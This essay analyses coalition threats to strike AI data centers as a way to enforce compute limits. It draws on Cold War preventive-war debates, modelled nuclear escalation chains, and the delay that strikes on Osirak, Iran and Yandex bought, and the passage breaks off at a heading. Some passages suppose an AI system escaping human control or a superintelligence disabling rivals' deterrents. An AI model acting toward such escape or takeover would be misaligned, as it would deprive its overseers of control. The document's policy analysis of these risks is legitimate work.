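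A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check from outside. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common training chip, needs around 140 megawatts of electricity. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and sales records can show where the chips went. A low limit is much harder to check in these ways. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers.

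A limit on training compute is closer to what worries people, since a company could use the same chips to answer customers' questions, but violations are harder to observe. An H100 running at a realistic speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days, using only as much electricity as some 1,200 American homes. A run 100 times larger would need 100,000 chips to finish in the same time. Spies could easily find that building, but they would need an informant or access to the computers to learn what the chips were doing.

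A limit on capability would be the most relevant to the danger but the hardest to enforce. It might forbid any model that can do AI research without human help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider such models especially destabilizing because each could help to build a better one. But Delaney calls even this line fuzzy, because automation increases by degrees. He describes how a state could add compute a little at a time and never give its rival a clear moment to act. The model's owner would also normally run the capability tests and could hide the results.

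The coalition could combine these limits, using a large cluster as the trigger for an inspection and threatening force only if the owner refused one. Inspectors who were let in could measure training compute and test the model themselves. A refusal would be a much clearer red line, because both sides can see it and it happens on a particular day. However, an owner might turn inspectors away for reasons other than hiding a violation. Saddam Hussein no longer had the weapons that the United States invaded Iraq to remove in 2003, but he had obstructed inspections partly because he didn't want Iran to learn how weak he was.

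## Preventive strikes on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs that were considered and rejected

If an AI project's owner ignored a threat, the coalition would have to decide whether to carry it out. American officials faced a similar choice when they considered attacking the Soviet Union after 1945 and China in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials hinted in 1969 that they might attack China. None of these attacks happened, though the stronger side had a large military advantage in each case.

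### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1955

Until August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project that built them, wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make such weapons before it became a threat. Some civilians went nearly as far, including the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted to use the threat of war to bring the Soviet Union into a world government. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, calls this a form of preventive war. David Blitz replies in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell proposed a conditional threat to prevent a war. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Russell would still have had to decide what to do if Stalin refused.

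American intelligence on the Soviet program was poor. On September 20, 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. The government also didn't know where all the important factories were, so it studied a general atomic war rather than a raid on a few sites. According to the historian David Holloway, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that the United States could drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities and still not win the war. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe.

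The Soviet test gave advocates of war a new argument, since the American lead would now shrink every year. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The Truman administration disowned the speech. A week later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Most supporters were more careful. Gentile explains that they often spoke cryptically because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal.

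The government had already rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union in NSC-68, a strategy paper that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department wrote between February and April 1950. Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous fall, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. But his team concluded that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

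*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) follows the debate under President Dwight Eisenhower to 1955. In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. The next year a study group for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering a deliberate war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to American principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do after winning, with a ruined and starving country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In January 1955 his administration's basic security policy formally ruled out preventive war.

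*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, attributes this restraint mainly to the American aversion to starting wars. It also cites the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less adventurous than Hitler. The moral objection was sincere, but the planners never had to decide whether to reject an attack they expected to work. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in the government, which gives some reason to doubt that morality alone would have prevented such an attack.

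### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled. William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed all this as talk. But *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) used declassified documents to show that officials had done a good deal of planning and that Bundy had led much of it.

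The planners had far better intelligence on China than their predecessors had on the Soviet Union. Spy planes and satellites photographed the main Chinese sites, but analysts misread the pictures. They assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far from finished, but in January 1964 it produced the highly enriched uranium that China needed for its first bomb.

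In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests, including propaganda, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might break an agreement it signed under pressure and an American attack could bring retaliation. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether an attack led to a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender. That June, officials at a White House meeting on the test ban talks discussed an "accidental drop" on the Chinese sites, according to a diary entry published in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

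In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. He would also have found it very hard to defend attacking another communist country with American help, even though the Soviet and Chinese governments were already quarreling bitterly.

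Taiwan was more willing. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its president, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down. He had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier, and he wanted plans with a realistic chance of success. In December, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The attack would have needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

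Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, questioned whether the danger justified preventive action. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power, because China's leaders had been cautious in practice and China could not inflict the kind of devastation on the United States that it would suffer in return. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his view that even long-range missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". He expected China to gain prestige and press its neighbors harder, but thought American reassurance could deal with that.

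Johnson's second study, finished in April 1964, examined an attack directly. He thought an attack might miss undiscovered sites and would probably delay the program by only four or five years, by which time China would have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson saw some advantages, including less reason for India to build a bomb. He also thought other countries might accept an attack if China were openly violating worldwide arms control agreements, but China would probably have tested a bomb before such agreements could be negotiated. Supporters of AI limits could face the same problem if they begin talks only after a dangerous project is well under way.

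On September 15, 1964, the secretaries of state and defense, the CIA director and Bundy agreed that it would be better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". President Lyndon Johnson approved their recommendation that day. The recommendation left open the options of attacking if war broke out for other reasons and of approaching Moscow again. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had "no importance" against either superpower. The State Department's analysis was not Johnson's only reason for restraint. He was also campaigning as the peace candidate and wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War.

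China tested its bomb on October 16. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time but would probably come within six to eight months. Debris from the explosion showed that the bomb contained uranium, not plutonium. A commando raid that destroyed the supposed reactor at Baotou would have left the uranium plant at Lanzhou running.

That December George Rathjens, an arms control official, disputed Robert Johnson's conclusions. He argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States much more than it would hurt China, and he thought Johnson had given too little weight to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, so the decision not to strike China may have contributed to that spread. But China did not attack its neighbors with its nuclear weapons or use them as cover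 for a general campaign of conquest, and Burr and Richelson think a strike would have done far more harm than good.

### Soviet soundings in 1969

By 1969, China had a small, rudimentary nuclear force, and its alliance with the Soviet Union had collapsed. On March 2, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island, and more fighting followed. On August 18, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer posing as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

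The best-known account of the argument in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote in his memoir that the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted a massive nuclear attack, while others preferred a limited strike on nuclear sites. General Nikolai Ogarkov warned that one or two bombs could not defeat such a large country and that the Chinese would fight on. The memoir needs to be read with some care because, as Burr (2001) points out in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969*, Shevchenko had sounded much more hawkish when he spoke to an American diplomat at the time.

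American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov. The State Department called his question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet strike below fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". One of his staff, William Hyland, thought a limited Sino-Soviet war would not be a disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic consultants warned that a strike would unsettle Asia and Europe, and that China might suspect the United States of helping to arrange it.

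On August 27 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a possible strike. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reports that Chinese leaders had dismissed earlier Soviet threats but believed this one, and soon agreed to negotiate. They then began to fear that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Mao and other leaders left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert. The United States also held a nuclear alert that month, for reasons that are still unclear. One explanation, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, is that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet strike on China.

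It is still unclear whether Soviet leaders seriously intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into talks. If they did consider attacking, they had good reasons not to. American analysts thought a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese threat, and Premier Zhou Enlai had warned that China would respond with a war without boundaries. To make that warning credible, China relied more on its enormous army than on its few bombs. Gerson calls the episode a rare success for nuclear threats, but the Soviet Union obtained only border talks, and China kept its nuclear program.

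### When states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted such facilities or materials, and says governments seriously considered force on several others.

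Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks, or serious plans for them, were more likely when the states had fought each other before, when the state seeking weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies conflicted. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 and got the same result for earlier fighting, but they used the original data, so they didn't check how Fuhrmann and Kreps had classified each case. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states, and governments that felt threatened enough were willing to risk both.

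That finding provides little evidence about attacking a great power. Iraq, Syria and Iran were all weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Many other attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, took place during wars that had already begun. Governments mostly held back where retaliation would have been worst, so there are no attacks that show how severe it would have been. The data exclude the Soviet soundings of 1969 because China already had nuclear weapons.

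Treating considering a strike and launching one as the same outcome is also misleading, because it makes Kennedy's interest in bombing China look like evidence that governments will accept great risks, even though Johnson decided against a strike in September 1964. Johnson's decision is probably a better guide than the raid on Osirak to whether the United States would bomb a Chinese data center.

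### How a decision about AI would differ

Foreign governments would find an AI project harder to assess than the Chinese nuclear program. In 1964 American analysts had photographs of the right buildings but misunderstood them because they expected China to copy earlier programs. An analyst today might assume that the next dangerous model will need a bigger cluster than the last one, and overlook a rival with a more efficient method. A nuclear test at least reveals that a country has built a working bomb, whereas a developer can finish training a model without anyone outside noticing. When China tested its first bomb, eleven of the thirteen American stations able to detect the electromagnetic pulse did so, and aircraft collected the debris.

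AI could also change the balance of power much faster than China's bomb did. Mao ordered the nuclear program in January 1955, and China first tested a bomb nearly ten years later. Even then, it had few ways to deliver one. In 1965 American naval intelligence predicted that China would have submarine-launched missiles within a few years, but China did not test-launch one from a submarine until the early 1980s. Robert Johnson spent about a year and a half on his studies, longer than a large training run takes. Governments would have more time if they started such studies when a developer began building the data center, but they would then know even less about the model.

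The strongest argument for treating AI differently is that leaders might not expect deterrence to work if they let a rival build superintelligence. President Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb in 1964 because the United States would still be able to destroy China if it used one. A state with superintelligence might find a way to disable its rivals' weapons, and if the system escaped human control, there might be no government to deter.

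Mao had spoken calmly of a nuclear war that might kill half of humanity, and in 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote of his "madness" and argued for destroying the Chinese program. Bundy reported that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that Americans have feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than the danger justified. If the United States had attacked in 1964, its leaders might have kept believing they had stopped a madman, because nobody would have seen how China behaved with the bomb.

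The Chinese case is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what a rival government would do with superintelligence. Its leaders would still have cities to lose, and other states could deter them at least until the new system had produced a reliable defense against nuclear missiles. The case is much less reassuring about a system that nobody controls, because Robert Johnson could study how China had behaved in earlier crises, but no one has observed a superintelligence. However, a project that might escape control also endangers its owner, which was never true of the Chinese bomb. A coalition could therefore at least try to convince the owner that it was in danger too, whereas Kennedy had little hope of persuading Mao that China would be safer without nuclear weapons.

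## Escalation when the target state has nuclear weapons

Cold War planners never learned how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to a raid on a few of its buildings, because no one ordered such a raid. If the United States destroyed a single Chinese AI training site with conventional weapons and had no further aims, China would have to decide what the attack meant while it was still under way. Much of the danger comes from how little China would know at that point.

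### How one raid could widen

A raid on one data center could easily begin with attacks on several military bases. If the target were at Horinger, a data center hub in Inner Mongolia some 500 kilometers from the sea, bomber crews would want the radars and missile batteries along their route destroyed first. Cruise missiles would put no crews at risk, but they would have to get past the same defenses. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, seven bombers dropped the heaviest bombs, but more than 125 aircraft took part, and Israel had already spent over a week attacking Iran's air defenses.

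Chinese officers would see radars failing and missiles approaching before they knew the target. China has built a field of silos for nuclear missiles about 300 kilometers west of Horinger, so the officers might think at first that the Americans were attacking the silos. American officers could make a similar mistake. Meta and Google run data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which also contains the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. Natalie Balents points out in Defense.info that more than 300 data centers in northern Virginia are a short drive from the Pentagon and the CIA.

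*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines a related danger. Nuclear forces are entangled with conventional ones when they share equipment, or when conventional weapons can threaten them. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles. If an enemy attacked one to win a conventional battle, the United States might think it was preparing a nuclear attack. China's DF-26 missile poses a similar problem because it can carry either kind of warhead. If the United States destroyed DF-26 launchers to protect its bases on Guam, it might unintentionally destroy part of China's nuclear force.

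A data center could be entangled too. Outsiders may not know whether an army analyzes its radar or satellite data at a commercial site. A strike that cut the site's power lines or fiber cables might also cut off a command post that used them. China's nuclear commanders presumably have backup communications, but having to switch to them during an air raid would probably alarm them.

China could then retaliate by attacking the bases the bombers came from or an American data center. Either attack would put the president under pressure to hit back, and each government would probably think it was only responding to the other.

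The last step is the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. In 2025 China had around 600 warheads, and the American stockpile had about 3,700. China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders would find it more dangerous to wait if they believed that conventional attacks were destroying their missiles. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how fear of advanced AI could add to this pressure. A government that expected a rival's AI to help disable its arsenal might let more officers order a launch. It might also build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically, perhaps unless someone keeps canceling the launch. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental launch more likely.

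The escalation could stop at any step, and would probably stop before either side used a nuclear weapon. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 70 percent chance that China strikes American territory in reply. If it does, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the United States hits back, then a 30 percent chance that the fighting damages one side's nuclear forces, and then a 20 percent chance that this side uses a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives about a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, which is a very high risk to accept in order to destroy one building.

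### A proposal to study strikes on China

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. Among other things, he recommends that American officials hold an exercise to work out how they could keep China from developing AGI and at what point they would step in.

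Stokes wants the US government to consider options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to military strikes on Chinese data centers, including strikes before China has AGI, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). At an online event on September 3, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

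Stokes worries that China might get AGI before the United States does, and he wants Washington to be ready to steal or copy the technology if that happens. Unlike Yudkowsky and MIRI, he is not proposing to enforce a limit that applies to everyone.

The former Obama administration official quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) said that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but warned that this would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. He called bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com. He thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

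William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that bombing data centers because of how China might use them later would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

Some of Stokes's other conclusions are also arguments against a strike. He thinks that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, and that its arrival may be neither sudden nor observable. A president could therefore risk war to deny China an advantage it might never get, without knowing whether the strike came too early or too late. These doubts are a good reason to hold the exercise, because officials might decide that a strike isn't worth the risk, as Robert Johnson did about the Chinese bomb in 1964. But publishing the idea has a drawback, because Chinese readers can't tell how seriously the American government takes it.

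Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, took it very seriously. Writing on the news site ifeng on September 4, he argued that Stokes might well return to government and that CNAS has long advised Washington on China. If the United States bombed a Chinese data center, he wrote, China should treat it as a declaration of war, strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, and hit targets in the United States with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He also wants China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. Hu said he was trying to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear.

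He wrote as a private citizen and noted that neither country's officials discuss such scenarios in public. China's government does not seem to have responded to the report. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that Chinese state media compared the idea to terrorism, but names no outlet. A milder commentary on Chinese Press, a Chinese-language site in Canada, accepted that a think tank's report is not American policy but complained that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere.

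The conventional missiles are the most alarming part of Hu's plan. American satellites would detect the launch within a minute or two but couldn't identify the type of warhead. The president would have about half an hour to decide whether the United States was under nuclear attack. In the 2000s Congress refused to fund a plan to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles, largely because Russia might have mistaken a conventional launch for a nuclear one.

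### Nuclear-armed states that have absorbed conventional strikes

On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it said belonged to militant groups. It avoided Pakistan's armed forces and told Pakistan early in the operation that it was doing so. Pakistan shot down some of the Indian aircraft anyway.

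The next day India started attacking Pakistani air defenses, including a system at Lahore. Captain Shiv Kumar, an Indian naval officer posted to Indonesia, later said that India had lost aircraft because the government had ordered its forces not to hit military targets, and that they then changed tactics. India's embassy said the press had quoted him out of context. On May 10 India hit several air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired missiles and drones at Indian bases the same day. It also reportedly called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear arsenal, though its defense minister denied this. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, after American officials pressed both to stop.

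The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is evidence that two nuclear powers can bomb each other and then stop. But India set out to hit only a few buildings, and within four days it had also hit air defenses and then a base near Pakistan's nuclear command.

In October 2026, Ukraine struck data centers belonging to the Russian company Yandex, the kind of target that a coalition enforcing AI limits would want to hit. On the night of October 7, drones set fire to a data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and put it out of action. The site reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). A second attack knocked out several modules of a data center in Kaluga on October 9, and a third shut down the one in Vladimir that weekend. Yandex has only six data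 centers in Russia. Payments and deliveries failed, and the disruption reached other countries where the company operates. Repairs will reportedly take months (RFE/RL, *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*). The Council on Foreign Relations reported that a few days later Ukraine hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building.

Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex data centers a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It was already bombing Ukraine, so it is hard to tell whether any later raid was a response to these strikes. Russia had also used only conventional weapons after earlier Ukrainian attacks on targets much more closely tied to Russia's nuclear forces, including an early-warning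 radar at Armavir in May 2024 and long-range bombers at several air bases in June 2025.

The Yandex strikes are a poor guide to what China or the United States would do in peacetime, because Russia had already been fighting Ukraine for more than four years. Losing three data centers did not force it to decide whether to start a war. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so when its drones damaged the radar at Armavir, Russian officers had no reason to think a nuclear strike would follow. Chinese officers could not be so sure if American missiles destroyed one of their radars. Russia also had little chance of building superintelligence first. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a university close to the Kremlin estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the leaders in AI.

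India and Pakistan were not at war when India attacked, so their case is closer to a peacetime strike. But they had fought limited clashes over Kashmir for decades, and each had some idea of what the other would tolerate. India was also attacking militants whom Pakistan claimed not to support. A government that had just lost its best chance of building superintelligence would find it harder to declare victory and stop. And if the United States bombed China, no outside power would have as much influence over both sides as Washington had over India and Pakistan.

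### Sites at home, abroad and under protection

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute that most American and Chinese data centers will be on their owners' home territory, which gives them some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Nuclear threats are also most believable when a country is defending its own territory. Goldstein and Salib think the United States could still deter an invasion this way, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A raid on a single building is much less serious than an invasion, so China would struggle to convince anyone that it would respond with nuclear weapons, though it could easily convince them that it would respond with conventional ones.

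Striking a site in a third country carries less risk of nuclear war. American and Chinese firms have invested heavily in data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia, because neighboring Singapore has little room for more. If the United States bombed a Chinese company's data center in Johor, China would lose property, but its own territory would not be attacked. But the United States would have attacked a country it has no quarrel with, when it could have pressed Malaysia to cut off the electricity. Vogt and Kollars likewise find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly, and suggest that it could use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to their data centers there. A strike on Taiwan would be more dangerous because China claims the island. Developers are building data centers in the south of Taiwan, and Chinese missiles landing there might look like the start of an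 invasion.

The response to an attack on a small state with a powerful protector is the hardest to predict. North Korea, Yudkowsky's example, has defense treaties with China and Russia as well as its own bombs. Neither ally would want to fight over a North Korean data center, but each might fear looking weak if it did nothing. The coalition would have to guess what they would do, and the United States guessed wrong about China in October 1950. China warned, through India's ambassador, that it would enter the Korean War if American troops moved into the North. American leaders mostly took this for a bluff, and within weeks their troops were fighting Chinese soldiers. A coalition would do better to ask China to get the data center closed, especially since an uncontrolled AI system would endanger China too.

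### Safeguards and their side effects

Building data centers far from cities, as the MAIM proposal recommends, would mean fewer deaths in a raid and so less reason for the target state to retaliate. Developers are already moving to remote areas for cheap energy, and Vogt and Kollars report that 67 percent of new American facilities are planned for rural areas. But militaries also put missiles in remote places. One campus they list would use 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, where the Air Force has about 150 nuclear missile silos. For this safeguard to work, developers would have to stay away from silos as well as cities.

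A government could also keep its nuclear command and communications out of large AI data centers, and announce that it had done so. Acton thought unilateral steps were the only feasible place to start reducing entanglement. India and Pakistan go further by exchanging lists of their nuclear facilities every January, under a 1988 agreement not to attack them. The United States and China could exchange lists of the data centers that serve their nuclear forces, but each might fear giving the other a list of targets. The owner of a forbidden project might also falsely list its site, or move some real nuclear communications there to protect it.

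Hotlines have a mixed record. India and Pakistan settled their 2025 ceasefire in a call between the heads of their military operations. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI, and Stokes recommends putting AGI on the agenda.

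Iran has twice given advance notice of an attack on American forces, and both times the fighting stopped soon afterward. In January 2020, it warned Iraq before it retaliated for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani by firing missiles at a base that housed American troops. More than 100 soldiers suffered brain injuries, but nobody died, and Trump did not retaliate. In June 2025, Iran warned the United States before firing at its base in Qatar, and Trump publicly thanked it. But Iran did not need to destroy any particular target. If a coalition had to destroy a project's chips, advance notice would give the owner time to copy the model weights and put its air defenses on alert, and the coalition might then have to attack more of those defenses.

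Supporters of these safeguards can argue that a raid is most likely to lead to nuclear war through a misunderstanding, and that governments can survive a raid if they prevent that misunderstanding. The safeguards would also make the threat of a raid more believable, so the project's owner might give in before a raid took place.

The opposite argument goes back to at least 1954, when the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart said that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely (quoted in *Revisiting the stability–instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*). Similarly, a president who would refuse to order a raid with a 2 percent chance of nuclear war might order one with a 1 percent chance.

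Suppose a crisis has a 5 percent chance of leading to a raid, and a raid has a 2 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. The overall risk is then one in 1,000. If safeguards halve the danger of each raid but raise the chance of a raid to 15 percent, the overall risk rises by half. The safeguards would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of a raid stayed below 10 percent.

Hotlines and a separate nuclear command seem worth having in any case, because they would help in a war over Taiwan as much as in one over AI, and they don't make data centers easier to destroy. Building data centers in remote places is more likely to backfire. If a government moves its largest ones into the desert, fewer civilians would die in a strike, but its rival would also have one less reason not to attack.

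## How much delay a strike would buy

A government that runs even a small risk of nuclear war to bomb a data center should know what it would gain. The most it can expect is a delay, because the bombing wouldn't destroy published research or copies of the model in other countries. Delays are hard to estimate, and scholars still disagree about how much time Israel gained by bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

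### Osirak and Iran

People who consider the Osirak raid a success point out that Iraq never built a bomb. Rodman's *Nuclear Installations in the Crosshairs* presents an excerpt from a book whose subtitle credits Israel with stopping both Iraq and Syria from getting a bomb. Peter Ford was more cautious in his 2004 thesis, *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. He thought the raid had devastated Iraq's program and delayed it, but would be hard to repeat because governments have since scattered and fortified their nuclear sites.

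Dan Reiter, a political scientist at Emory University, doubted that the raid caused any substantial delay, according to a summary of his work on the blog Duck of Minerva. He argued that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had tried.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources to conclude that the Osirak raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Until then, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, and political support for a bomb was "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Afterward, Saddam Hussein increased the number of scientists and the funding tenfold, Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports. The Duelfer Report, which American investigators wrote after the 2003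 invasion, similarly found that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into secret uranium enrichment by the mid-1980s, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005). Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted this work in 1991.

The two sides mostly disagree about what Saddam would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that enrichment was a harder and slower route than plutonium, so the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb if he would have sought one anyway, but brought it closer if he wouldn't have. Her evidence makes the second possibility more likely, but nobody can test it. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that an attacker may feel safer than it is once the surviving work has gone underground.

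*Attacking the Atom*, a 2011 article by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that some attacks on nuclear programs had delayed them, but mostly under conditions that no longer exist. The strike on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar is one of the better cases for the attacker. Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor, nobody has found evidence that it built another, and within four years of the strike it was in a civil war.

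Estimates of how long the strikes of June 2025 had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from months to years. A preliminary report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. The CIA's director said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and a Pentagon spokesman later estimated one to two years. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could resume enriching some uranium within months. These estimates don't all contradict one another, because a country can run a few hundred centrifuges long before it has rebuilt a large plant. It was also unclear what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium, and in November the IAEA reported that it had not been able to verify the stock since the strikes.

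President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites, but the United States and Israel attacked again eight months later. The second attack suggests that neither government considered the first delay sufficient. The interval doesn't show how fast Iran was rebuilding, because the two governments also had aims unrelated to the nuclear program.

### What the owner would have to replace

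A strike on an AI project would destroy some things that the owner could replace within an hour and others that it might not be able to buy at all. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to replace, with rough times.

| Part of the project | Fastest replacement | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Immediate | Methods that only a few people know |
| Model weights | Under an hour, from a copy | No copy elsewhere, so the owner must train the model again |
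| Staff | Months, by hiring from other projects | Governments that stop researchers from moving |
| Building | About four months, in a converted factory | Construction from scratch |
| Power equipment | Months, with gas generators | Waits of over two years for large transformers |
| Chips | Months, with money and a willing supplier | An embargo |

A two-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second line, so the owner would lose the weights in a strike only if it kept them at one site, perhaps for secrecy.

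An owner in a hurry can replace the building. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips. It used gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. Most owners take longer, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025.

Whether the owner can replace the chips depends mainly on who will sell to it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that growth continues, manufacturers will sell about one and a half times as much computing power in the next year as in all previous years combined. An owner with money and access to the market could soon replace what it had lost, but one under an embargo would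 struggle, as Yandex probably will.

### Amazon's recovery in the Gulf

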